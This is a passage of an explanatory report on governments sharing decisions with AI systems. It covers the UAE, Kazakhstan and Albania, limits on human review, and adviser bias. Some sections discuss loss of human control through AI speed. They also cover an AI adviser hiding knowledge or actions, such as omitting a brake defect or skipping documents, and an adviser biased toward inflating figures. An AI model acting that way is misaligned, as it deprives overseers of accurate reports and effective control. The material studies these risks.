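# Governing jointly with AI across gaps in speed, information and embodied experience

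## What it means to govern together with an AI system

Joint government is an arrangement in which people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both shape binding public or corporate decisions. The system's influence can range from mild, as when a cabinet reads its analysis before deciding, to strong, as when a procurement office must accept the winning bid it picks. Since 2025, authorities in the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Albania have each announced such an arrangement, giving the software the title of adviser, board member and minister respectively.

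An AI system that helps govern differs from a human colleague in speed, information and embodied experience. The speed gap arises because the system can produce decisions far faster than people can understand and respond to them. The information gap is the difference between the information the system has about a decision and what the people responsible for it know. The system also has no embodied experience, which is what a being learns, and comes to care about, by having a body and living with the consequences of events. A minister who closes a hospital, for example, knows that they may one day need treatment there.

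Proposed remedies for these gaps include a human signature on every decision, compulsory waiting periods and limited terms of authority. Whether a remedy is suitable depends on how much authority the system holds, and official announcements tend to be vaguest about this.

### The vocabulary of delegation

When one party delegates a task to another, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. Voters delegate to a parliament, the parliament to a cabinet and the cabinet to its officials, so nearly everyone in public life is both an agent and a principal. Delegation can go wrong at every link because the agent may know things the principal does not, or may want something different.

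Engineers use the word "agent" in another sense, which causes some confusion. Agentic AI is software that breaks a goal into steps and works through them with little prompting. If such a system plans and carries out twenty steps on its own but only produces a memo, it has a great deal of technical autonomy but no authority.

A cabinet that delegates to an AI system also relies on the people who build it, choose its data, write its instructions and can change them later. The announcement never mentions these people, and the cabinet may not have thought of them as holding any power.

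A mandate is a grant of authority that states the agent's task, limits and term. A housing department might let a system approve repairs of up to 5,000 euros each, in public flats only, for one year. Supervision during that year can take two main forms. With a human in the loop, each decision waits until a person approves it, while with a human on the loop, decisions take effect unless a supervising person steps in.

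A decision is legitimate when people have reason to accept it as rightful even if they dislike it. A lawful and sensible decision can still lack legitimacy. Whether joint government can be legitimate is a separate question from how it divides authority.

### Four degrees of shared authority

Suppose a city wants to buy ambulances and has an AI system that can compare the bids. The city can give the system any of four degrees of authority.

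The lowest degree of joint governance is advice. For example, an AI system ranks the bids for a contract, and the ranking has no legal effect until an official signs the contract. The official may follow the ranking, ignore it or never open it.

Giving the system a vote goes further. The city sets up a purchasing committee of four people and the system, with one vote each. The people can outvote the system, but they must count its vote.

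The next arrangement is a delegated decision within a mandate. The system itself awards the contract if the price is under a ceiling and the bidder has passed certain checks. The award binds the city, but the council can still examine it, reverse it where the law allows, and narrow or withdraw the mandate.

At the top stands a decision without review, where the award binds the city and nobody has the power to set it aside.

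Most real arrangements fit one of these degrees, depending on whether the system's output takes effect without a person adopting it and, if so, whether a person can undo it afterwards. Advice takes effect only if a person adopts it. A delegated decision takes effect on its own but can be undone, while a decision without review takes effect and cannot be undone. A vote is harder to place because it takes effect automatically but is only part of a decision. A human in the loop keeps the system at the level of advice, at least in law, while a human on the loop supervises a delegated decision. Neither form of supervision fits neatly when the system votes on a board, because people approve the joint result but no one approves the system's own vote.

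Few legislatures would grant a machine the highest degree on purpose, but it can arise without anyone granting it. The council's right to cancel the ambulance contract is of little use if the old fleet has already been scrapped, or if no councillor can tell a bad award from a good one. So the second question must cover what people can do in practice as well as what the statute permits.

The degrees apply to individual tasks rather than to whole systems. The same software may advise on a budget and also decide parking permit applications under a mandate, which is one reason a single title for it explains little.

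### Formal authority and actual influence

All four degrees describe formal authority, the right to decide under the rules. Influence is the difference that the system's output makes to the result. The system influenced the ambulance purchase if the city would have bought other ambulances had the system ranked the other bid first. Economists have a theory of this split between formal and real authority, and both officials and systems can have the first with little or none of the second. An official who signs every ranking unread keeps all of the formal authority but gives up most of the influence. A system with a vote on a board that is always unanimous has formal authority, but its vote has no influence.

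An AI system's influence is hard to measure from outside. The share of its recommendations that people accept is misleading, because if ministers accept 95 in 100, the system may be influencing them or they may have already decided to do the same thing. A better method is to have each minister write down a view before reading the recommendation, then count how often ministers change their minds. Better still, a government could withhold the recommendation on a random selection of items and compare the results. Even that would miss the influence of a summary that leaves out an awkward fact, if ministers read the same summary in both groups.

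The Emirati, Kazakh and Albanian governments do not appear to have published anything of this sort. Their cases are therefore good evidence of how states divide authority with an AI system, but almost no evidence of whether the system improved a decision. All three divide authority in much the same way. In each, the system's title or the rhetoric about it implied more power than officials have documented, and identifiable people or offices remained responsible.

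### The Emirati Cabinet's adviser

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the Cabinet and of all boards of federal entities and government companies from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. An official web page, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, now describes the board membership in the present tense. An advisory member is an adviser with a seat, so this role is the lowest of the four degrees.

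In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed went further, writing that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" and would become an "executive partner" (The National, *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting*, 2026). The same month the government renamed one of its main ministerial committees the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, links the change to a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The stated aim is "more autonomous execution and decision-making", which, taken literally, means delegating to AI.

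On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet launched something narrower, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which consists of 32 specialised assistants. According to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026), they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. They also follow up on decisions around the clock. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system connects new topics to past Cabinet decisions and produces a final recommendation on each subject. The sources use different names for the 32 components. WAM's English text calls them "advisors" and the Arabic text calls them assistants, while Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making*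 (2026) uses "advisers" in the headline and "assistants" in the article.

According to the announcement, the Cabinet also approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions "within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI and the new adviser, to keep work continuous and decisions fast. The Arabic version, WAM's *محمد بن راشد يترأس اجتماعاً لمجلس الوزراء*, describes the Cabinet issuing "its decisions" through this system. The Arabic noun for the system, *nizam*, can refer to software or to a body of rules.

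That leaves two readings of the announcement. The software might draft, circulate and track texts that ministers still approve, perhaps between meetings, in which case its role would be advisory and clerical. Or the Cabinet might let it issue certain routine decisions itself, which would be a mandate. Neither version of the announcement specifies a class of decisions the AI may take, names a minister who must sign, or provides a way to reverse a mistake. The possessive and the stated purpose of supporting decision-making both favour the first reading.

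Emirati specialists also said in Al Bayan's newspaper article *خبراء إماراتيون* (11 September 2026) that the adviser would help ministers without replacing the human role in making decisions. They belong to a national experts' programme and were explaining a policy, so their statements are weaker evidence than a published rule. One of them, Mohammed Al Ketbi, expected the next stage to include support for carrying out decisions as well as making them. Another, Sultan Al Raeesi, said that AI's growing role in policymaking needed clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability.

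Advice of this kind could still carry great weight. If one system supplies the impact assessment, the relevant precedents, the foreign comparisons and the recommendation, a minister who wants to disagree has to find supporting material elsewhere. WAM reported that the adviser would serve both the renamed ministerial council, which reviews policies and sends recommendations to the Cabinet, and the Cabinet itself. If both bodies start from the same analysis, the Cabinet's review would be a weaker check on the council's than if each had a separate one.

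A different system, used by the Executive Council of the emirate of Abu Dhabi, shows in more detail how such advice enters a meeting. According to Gulf News' *AI is now helping Abu Dhabi's Executive Council analyse proposals*, the AI Committee System reads the proposals beforehand and summarises every agenda item. During the meeting it suggests questions and helps with fact-checking and recommendations. It also prepares the minutes and the list of follow-up actions. The platform links its outputs to the original papers so that members can check them. When the system was first used in September 2026, Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed's approvals included an expansion of public nurseries from about 3,000 places to 12,000 by 2029. Formally, the Crown Prince alone gave the approval, but it is unknown how much the system's summary shaped it. Because the system writes both the briefing and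 the minutes, it also influences the official record of the meeting.

Later reports on the federal programme describe plans. On 13 October the ministerial council discussed a phased rollout of AI agents and several projects still under development, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026). On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026), the strategy aims to at least halve the time that government operations and strategy-making take, and to raise the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%. Nobody can tell whether the government has met the second target without a baseline and a definition of accuracy. There seems to be no public account of what the Cabinet's adviser has recommended on any subject, or of how often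 ministers rejected its advice. Such an account is unlikely because the system's own principles protect the confidentiality of Cabinet business.

### A seat on a Kazakh board

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, with large interests in oil and gas, mining, energy, transport and communications. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. In October 2025 the fund presented an AI system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), to the country's president. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. Nurlan Zhakupov, who runs the fund's management board, said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". On its face this is the second degree, a vote, and it is the boldest formal claim of the three cases.

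SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, AlemLLM. It analyses regulations, Samruk-Kazyna's archive and every board decision since 2008, which no director is likely to have read in full. The fund's *Annual Report 2025* records that SKAI has taken part in six board meetings since its introduction. The fund did not report there what SKAI contributed at those meetings, whether it voted, or whether it changed any decision.

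The fund's other documents give SKAI a lesser title. Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 sustainability report lists SKAI as one of eight board members, with a joining date of 26 September 2025, but counts only four independent directors, all of them people. Leaving SKAI out of that count seems right, because an independent director is supposed to have no ties to the company, and SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies.

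The terms of the appointment appear in a draft prospectus that Kazakhstan's national railway company prepared for investors in Hong Kong. The company had to explain who controls its owner, Samruk-Kazyna. The section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* lists the prime minister, the head of the management board, four independent directors, and SKAI, which the government, as sole shareholder, appointed as "an additional member on a pilot basis". The stated purpose is greater transparency and better decisions. The government appoints the fund's directors and can end their powers early. That section contains nothing about whether SKAI can vote, how long the pilot will last or how the government will judge it.

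The press release and the prospectus do not strictly contradict each other, since a pilot member could have a vote. But companies word prospectuses carefully, and this one is more cautious than the press release. Until the fund publishes a record of votes, the safest description of SKAI is an adviser with a seat and a vote that its owner has announced but not shown in use.

Even if SKAI had a real vote, that vote might matter little. At the end of 2025 the board had seven human members. If all seven vote and a simple majority decides, an eighth vote can change the outcome only by turning a four-to-three win into a tie. If one director is absent or barred from voting by the fund's conflict-of-interest rules, the other six could split three to three, and SKAI would decide. Its analysis of seventeen years of board decisions could easily sway more outcomes than its vote, since directors may read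 the analysis before they vote.

A harder problem is that SKAI's wider use inside the fund could weaken the board's check on management. Samruk-Kazyna also uses the name SKAI for a family of AI assistants for procurement, finance, investments, risk management and other work, and plans to merge them into one. If managers use SKAI to prepare an investment proposal and SKAI then assesses it for the directors, the assessment will not catch errors that both stages share.

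### Albania's "minister"

Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use the Albanian state's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister of state for artificial intelligence, the highest title of the three cases, with a role in public procurement. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, published in February 2026, quotes Rama's promise that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". In the same statement Rama limited Diella to an advisory role. He said that the government was not delegating the responsibility to govern or to take final decisions, and that Diella would do what it does better than people, which is to process data and give answers quickly.

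Rama treats Diella's lack of embodied experience as a qualification. He often calls Albania "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, and argues that technology has no friends and no fear of reprisals. He has a point, because living among the governed gives officials knowledge and also leaves them owing favours. But the people who build and run the system also have friends and relatives, which weakens his argument.

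A criminal investigation soon lent the objection some support. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed and operates Diella, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors allege that AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. Courts have yet to decide the case. AKSHI's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest, according to El País, and the authorities have frozen more than 40 million euros in assets, according to a report by the news agency EFE that ABC Color carried in September 2026. EFE also noted that nothing so far suggests anyone used Diella itself for the alleged fraud, so the investigation provides little evidence about how the software performs. It does bear on the principal's position, because the government wanted to take tenders away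 from compromised officials but had the replacement built by an agency whose leaders now face charges over tenders.

There are no results yet by which to judge the promise. In February, Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in Balkan law at King's College London, told El País that it was too early for a proper assessment. That still seemed true in the autumn, a year after the appointment, when Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that its managers had barely finished drafting the technical specifications. Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, described it to EFE as a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

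The opposition had asked from the start whom the police would arrest if the virtual minister made a mistake or helped a fraud. Thirty-nine Democratic Party lawmakers took a version of that question to the Constitutional Court, challenging two presidential decrees of September 2025. One decree made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The lawmakers argued that the president had used the decrees to create a new ministry and new powers without a legal basis. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority and left the decrees in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026).

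The court's full reasoning followed in November, and Radio Nacional has summarised it. Much of it concerns jurisdiction. The decrees address one person, the prime minister, and lay down no general rule, so the court could not review them in the abstract. The lawmakers could not bring a dispute over competences either, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The court answered the claim that Diella did not qualify to be a minister by finding that nobody had appointed it as one. It found that Diella is a platform for processing procurement data faster, with no legal personality or capacity to act independently.

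Beyond the decrees, the judges set out principles for any public body that uses AI. A technical system cannot create, widen, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to state bodies. If its results may affect people's rights, its use needs a clear and foreseeable legal basis, human and institutional oversight, and a way to suspend it if its data may have been corrupted. The body or official to whom the law assigns the power always remains responsible.

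This answers the opposition's question in principle. EFE had pointed out that the government never designated a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. By the court's reasoning, the government did not have to, because the law already assigns every public power to a body or official, and using software does not change which one. Of the four degrees, the court placed Diella at advice. Its reasoning leaves less room for a delegated decision, and a decision without review would be very hard to reconcile with it.

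One judge agreed with the result but not the reasoning. This judge argued that the individual character of the decrees was enough to decide the case. The judge also argued that the majority risked blocking later applicants by addressing questions the lawmakers had not raised, because the court might then regard those questions as settled.

The principles have not yet been tested on a hard case. An official responsible for a tender can reasonably answer for it if the system's ranking is one of several documents to consider and there is time to check it. This is harder if the system has compared thousands of documents overnight and the official has an hour. The court's rule makes the official responsible in both situations, but the official has little chance to exercise that responsibility in the second.

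## How large the speed gap is and why it matters

An official with an hour to check an AI's ranking of thousands of documents faces the speed gap. The size of the gap depends on how speed is measured. Speed can mean reaction time (the delay before an answer begins), output (the amount of text or number of decisions per minute), the number of copies of a system working in parallel, or the length of the whole decision cycle, from when someone raises a problem to when the remedy takes effect. The same system can be slower than a person by one of these measures and thousands of times faster by another.

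Lawmakers' trouble keeping pace with AI development is a separate problem from the speed gap. Developers release new models every few months, while a statute can take years. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed. A parliament could solve that problem and still have a speed gap, because even if no new models were released, today's software could decide parking permits faster than officials could read the applications.

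### How fast people work

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist, for example, copies two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 28 and 45 for reading.

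The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, uses typing as an example: pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. Some neuroscientists object to leaving so much out. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's argument that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. That objection matters little here, because checking a government decision is deliberate thought.

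Reading speed is a more useful figure than bits per second for planning an office's work. Approving or rejecting a case conveys at most one bit, yet it takes far longer than a tenth of a second, because most of the time goes on reading. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. An average reader would need 21 minutes to read a 5,000-word impact assessment without pausing to check a figure or think about an objection.

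### How fast machines work

People sometimes react faster than AI models. When people pick out pictures of animals from other pictures, their eyes begin to respond after about 0.12 seconds, according to *A high-capacity model for one shot association learning in the brain*. The quickest language model takes 0.19 seconds to begin its answer, according to *Comparison of Models*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The most capable models take much longer to start because they reason first. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, takes 198 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. Recognising an animal is much easier than assessing a tender, so these figures show only that a powerful system need not be quick to respond.

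AI models can write faster than people type or read. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's speed as 62 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. A common rule of thumb is that a token is three-quarters of an English word, which makes this about 2,800 words a minute, or 23 times as fast as the advanced typist and 12 times as fast as the average reader. Much of this text is reasoning that users may never see, so the model produces finished work more slowly than these figures suggest.

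If there were only one copy, a dozen people could manage a twelvefold gap by sharing the reading. But an office can run as many copies as it can pay for. If each of the 32 assistants that advise the Emirati Cabinet wrote at the speed of Claude Fable 5.1, together they would produce about 90,000 words a minute, and it would take more than 370 people to keep up. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*.

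Times for complete tasks vary widely too. On Artificial Analysis's mix of office, coding and science tasks, the fastest model averages 0.6 minutes per task, while Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting averages 41.5. In a coding test by Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that maintains a web programming framework, Claude Fable 5.1 took a median of 5.4 minutes per run and Claude Opus 5 took 9.7, and the two succeeded equally often. The Artificial Analysis figures cover only the time a model spends generating text, so they leave out any wait for a person, a laboratory or a builder.

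### Why faster analysis may not mean faster government

Those waits limit how much a government can gain from a fast system. Suppose a city takes 100 working days to redesign its bus network: 20 for analysis and drafting, 40 for public consultation, and 40 for hiring drivers and moving stops. If an AI system does the analysis and drafting a thousand times faster, the project still takes 80 days. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If the system speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole process speeds up by

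1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

The system does 20% of the work on the bus network 1,000 times as fast, so the whole project goes only 1.25 times as fast. If 99% of the work on a parking permit is clerical, the same system makes the process about 91 times as fast. Differences in the share of work that the system can speed up are the main reason the ratio of machine speed to human speed varies so much between tasks.

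The law also helps in judging official targets, such as the Emirati aim of at least halving the time that government operations take. Faster analysis alone can achieve that only where analysis takes up at least half of the time. Where it takes less, the government would also have to shorten another step, and consultation may be the easiest to shorten.

Physical steps and experiments are harder to speed up. Concrete has to set, and a city that wants to know whether a heating subsidy reduces winter deaths has to wait for a winter. An AI system can design the trial in minutes and analyse the results as soon as they arrive. It can also simulate the outcome beforehand, but the simulation is only as reliable as the assumptions the trial is meant to test.

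Consultation is slow because people have to speak and others have to listen. If a hundred residents each read out a three-minute statement, the hearing lasts five hours. A councillor who read the statements instead would still need almost four hours, based on the average speeds Brysbaert found for reading aloud and silently. Reading a summary would be far quicker, but its writer would decide which complaints the councillor heard about.

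Even agents that consult only each other run into limits. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, describes an experiment by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard University. Each agent saw only part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of fewer than 16 agents gathered too little evidence, while larger groups split into rival camps. Guessing a flag is very different from making policy, so the threshold of 16 doesn't carry over to a cabinet. But the result suggests that adding agents can make agreement harder when each has seen only part of the evidence.

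Zheng and Meister point out that roads and intersections are designed for creatures that process 10 bits per second. They expect people to rebuild roads for machines once the last human driver retires, and advise humans to keep out of the way after that. Government hearings, objection periods and appeals are also designed for human speed. Governments could rebuild these procedures for machines too, but citizens could not avoid their own government as they might avoid the roads.

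### The arithmetic of review

The speed gap is widest where a system makes many small decisions, each of which takes effect with little delay. Suppose that ten officials review the decisions of a benefits system, that each works an eight-hour day and that each case takes six minutes. One official clears 80 cases a day and the team clears 800. If the system decides 80,000 cases a day, the officials see 1% of them. In general,

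share reviewed = (reviewers × minutes each works) ÷ (minutes per case × cases decided)

| Situation | Cases decided per day | Cases reviewed per day | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, six minutes per case | 80,000 | 800 | 1% |
| Twenty reviewers | 80,000 | 1,600 | 2% |
| Three minutes per case | 80,000 | 1,600 | 2% |
| One-tenth of the volume | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |
| Ten times the volume | 800,000 | 800 | 0.1% |
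| A thousand reviewers | 80,000 | 80,000 | 100% |

Doubling the staff and halving the time per case have the same effect on the share of cases reviewed, but very different effects on the quality of the review. In six minutes an average reader can read about 1,400 words, enough for a short file. To see all 80,000 cases, the ten officials would have to spend 3.6 seconds on each, enough to read about 14 words. No one would have read a file, but the office could still report that people had reviewed every decision.

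The volume of decisions is the number most likely to change. Hiring and training ten more officials may take months, while running ten times as many copies of the system may take only an afternoon and a larger budget. A team of fixed size will therefore see a shrinking share of the decisions unless someone limits the volume.

With a human in the loop, the system can finish only 800 cases a day, however fast it is. Another 79,200 join the queue daily, and the officials need 100 working days to clear one day's output. With a human on the loop, there is no queue, but those 79,200 decisions go out unread. If the system gets one case in a hundred wrong, it makes 800 mistakes a day, and officials who pick their cases at random will come across about eight. A random sample can give them a good estimate of the error rate, but it leaves the other 792 people with wrong decisions.

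At software companies, AI-written programs already appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls these programs "slopware."

### Does speed remove human control?

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* sets out the case that speed could make AI an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. It compares the situation to stopping a car. The distance a car needs to stop depends on the driver's reaction time as well as the brakes, so even perfect brakes are useless if the driver has no time to react. In this argument, "speed" may refer to how fast AI systems act, how fast developers produce new ones, how fast AI leads to other inventions such as weapons, or how fast society changes as a result. Only the first concerns the speed gap directly.

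The argument has four premises. AI Impacts also lists several objections, most of which bear on one premise in particular.

The argument begins with the claim that advances in AI may bring very rapid change in technology and society. AI Impacts objects that AI may not speed up progress much more than other kinds of technology do. The announcement about the 10,000 agents weakens that objection for mathematics, but the bus network shows why progress elsewhere could be much slower. If a benefits office's system decides 80,000 cases a day, though, rapid change has already happened there, regardless of any forecast about society.

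The next premise is that faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. The reply is that AI also makes it faster to detect risks and respond to them. This is a good reply for detection. A program could screen all 80,000 decisions and pass the most doubtful 1% to the officials, who would then have time to read every flagged case. But they would depend on the program to flag the right ones, and it would help less if it missed the same mistakes as the system it was screening. Speeding up the response is harder. A program can suspend a payment in a second, but if a person has to decide whether the suspension was right, that still takes six minutes.

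The argument then moves from less control to almost none, on the premise that events could become so fast that human choice plays a negligible part. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* responds that AI is likely to speed up human participation too. People will not read much faster, but they can read less and settle more cases with each decision. For example, a council that lowers the income limit for a benefit changes the rule for every later claim with one vote. This kind of control can survive a very fast system, as long as the council can foresee what its rule will do and finds out soon enough when it is wrong. The premise is therefore strongest where events are too varied for a general rule and too fast for people to judge one by one.

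The last premise is that a future humans do not keep choosing is likely to be bad by human standards. AI Impacts questions whether deliberate steering plays a large role in the survival of civilisations. It may not, since much of history was accidental. But until now those accidents have happened among people who had to live with the results and could push back. It is unclear how things would go if the people affected no longer had any part in the decisions.

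AI Impacts also objects to the argument as a whole, because predicting something as rare as the destruction of humanity requires strong evidence and the same reasoning would justify alarm about many other technologies. Both are fair objections to the conclusion about extinction, but they do not weaken the smaller claim that an office can lose control of its own decisions through speed. The review arithmetic is enough to support that claim.

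### When speed alone is the problem

Suppose one government uses an AI system that is fast but no wiser than its overseers. The system decides 80,000 benefit claims a day and makes the same kinds of mistakes as an official, just as often. Another government uses a system that is slow but wiser than its overseers. It makes one recommendation a month, on a subject such as the pension age, and its reasoning is hard for anyone in the ministry to follow.

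Any official who opens a wrong decision by the fast system can see that it is wrong, but many such decisions take effect before anyone opens them. Suppose that officials and the system each get one case in a hundred wrong, and that complaints take five working days to reveal the fault. By then, officials who decide 800 cases a day will have made 40 mistakes, and a system that decides 80,000 a day will have made 4,000, although each applicant faces the same risk of a wrong decision. The damage depends mainly on whether the office can undo it. Back payments can make up for most of the harm from a few days' delay, but they cannot reverse an eviction.

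Copies of an AI system can also make the same mistake at the same time, because one faulty instruction can affect every copy. Ten officials are unlikely to misread a new rule in the same way on the same morning. When decisions trigger other decisions, as automated trades do in a market crash, the harm can grow faster than the number of mistakes.

For these reasons some engineers make systems slow on purpose. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems*, a paper on digital archives, recommends this because fast systems tend to fail fast, while a slow failure leaves time to recover. But an archive has no impatient users, whereas at a benefits office every extra day hurts a claimant who cannot pay the rent.

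Slowness offers much less protection from the wiser system. The ministry already has a month to study each recommendation, and if no one there can judge the reasoning in that time, a year may not help. Asking whether the overseers would catch a mistake if they had unlimited time can help tell the two problems apart. If they would, the problem is speed; otherwise, it is what they know or can understand. Tournaments of StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, apply a similar idea. According to Zheng and Meister, machines playing against people in these tournaments are limited to a rate of actions that people can sustain, so a machine that still wins has probably played better.

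An AI system can use some of its speed to improve its judgement. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1 starts to answer after about two seconds and scores 38 on the index that Artificial Analysis uses to compare models. With more time to reason, it scores up to 50. A fast system might draft and compare a hundred pension plans while a minister reads one. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that adding agents would improve judgement much. In the experiments he reviews, more agents solve many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly.

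The problem OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved was hard, but mathematicians can check a proof line by line, however fast a machine produced it. A minister can check the sums in a pension plan, but may have to wait decades to find out whether the plan was wise.

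## What the better-informed party can do with its knowledge

A minister who will not learn for decades whether a pension plan was wise has to rely on whoever understands it best. If that is the AI system that drafted the plan, the minister faces the information gap, because the system has more information about the decision than the people responsible for it. Economists have long studied this problem between people, using models to calculate how much useful information a biased expert can give a superior and when the superior should hand over the decision. Most of these models assume that the superior knows how biased the expert is, but often nobody knows how biased an AI system is.

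### What the gap consists of

A party can hold data without understanding it. Kazakhstan's SKAI can analyse every decision its board has made since 2008, but a director who once argued against a pipeline may know better why the board rejected it. Extra data widen the information gap only if they help the system foresee the consequences of a decision better than people can. People may also know more than the system on some points, because much of what residents and officials know was never recorded.

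Economists distinguish hidden knowledge from hidden action. A system that ranks a city's ambulance bids has hidden knowledge if it finds that one model's brakes fail in hard frost and leaves this out of its report. Skipping half the pages of every bid would be a hidden action. A log of everything the system opened would expose the skipped pages, but it would not show a councillor which of ten thousand documents mattered. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) points out that more checking reliably improves an agent's behaviour when both sides know in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement. With hidden knowledge, the principal does not know what the better decision would have been.

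Even a full report may leave people unable to judge the reasoning behind it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes two reasons for this. The reasoning may be opaque, meaning that people cannot see it but could follow it if they were shown it, or incomprehensible, meaning that they could not follow it even with full access. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque but comprehensible, because it is a simple statistical model whose developer kept its workings secret. Opacity can still be hard to remove. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS in 2016, it could not compel disclosure and settled for written warnings to judges.

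Rost calls the gap in capability bounded if overseers can still judge the agent's work independently, and radical if they cannot. The gap between legislators and a central bank is bounded, because legislators with a few staff economists can tell whether inflation stayed on target. Rost expects that people will normally be unable to understand a system far more capable than any human institution, since its advantage would come from reasoning they cannot do. They could still check some of its answers, just as anyone can verify a completed sudoku without knowing how the solver found it. But many public decisions, such as how much to spend on flood defences, have no such check.

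### What a biased adviser can credibly say

An adviser can know everything relevant and still be of limited use if its aims differ slightly from those of the person it advises. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model of this problem. A better-informed party sends a message to another, who then makes a decision that affects both. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that sending it does not itself affect the sender's payoff and the listener cannot verify it.

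Suppose a council has to set a budget for flood defences. As far as the council knows, the right sum is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 million euros. An AI adviser knows the right sum, but its training has made it treat floods as slightly worse than the council does, so it always aims for 10 million more. The council knows about this bias. In units of 100 million euros, the state (the fact that only the adviser knows) is uniform on 0 to 1 and the bias is 0.1. The council's loss is the square of its error, so missing by 20 million is four times as bad as missing by 10 million.

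If the council believed every report, the system would add 0.1 to each. If the council subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the system would have reason to add 0.2. This makes exact reports unreliable, though a vague report can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in.

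Suppose the system can say only "low" or "high", with the border at *x*. On hearing "low", the council's best choice is the middle of the lower interval, *x* ÷ 2. On hearing "high", it is the middle of the upper interval, (*x* + 1) ÷ 2. When the right sum is exactly at the border, the system aims for *x* + 0.1. That target must lie halfway between the council's two possible budgets, because otherwise the system would gain by misreporting sums near the border:

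*x* + 0.1 = ½ × (*x* ÷ 2 + (*x* + 1) ÷ 2)

The solution is *x* = 0.3. The system knows the right sum exactly, but it can credibly convey only whether that sum is below or above 30 million euros. If it is below, the system says "low" and the council spends 15 million. If it is above, the system says "high" and the council spends 65 million.

A third interval would not fit. In this version of the model, each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, Massachusetts Institute of Technology). Even if the lowest interval had no width, three would need 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the whole range.

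If a sum is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval and the council picks the middle, the average squared error is the interval's width squared, divided by 12. The council's expected loss follows from this.

- With no information, the loss is 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.083.
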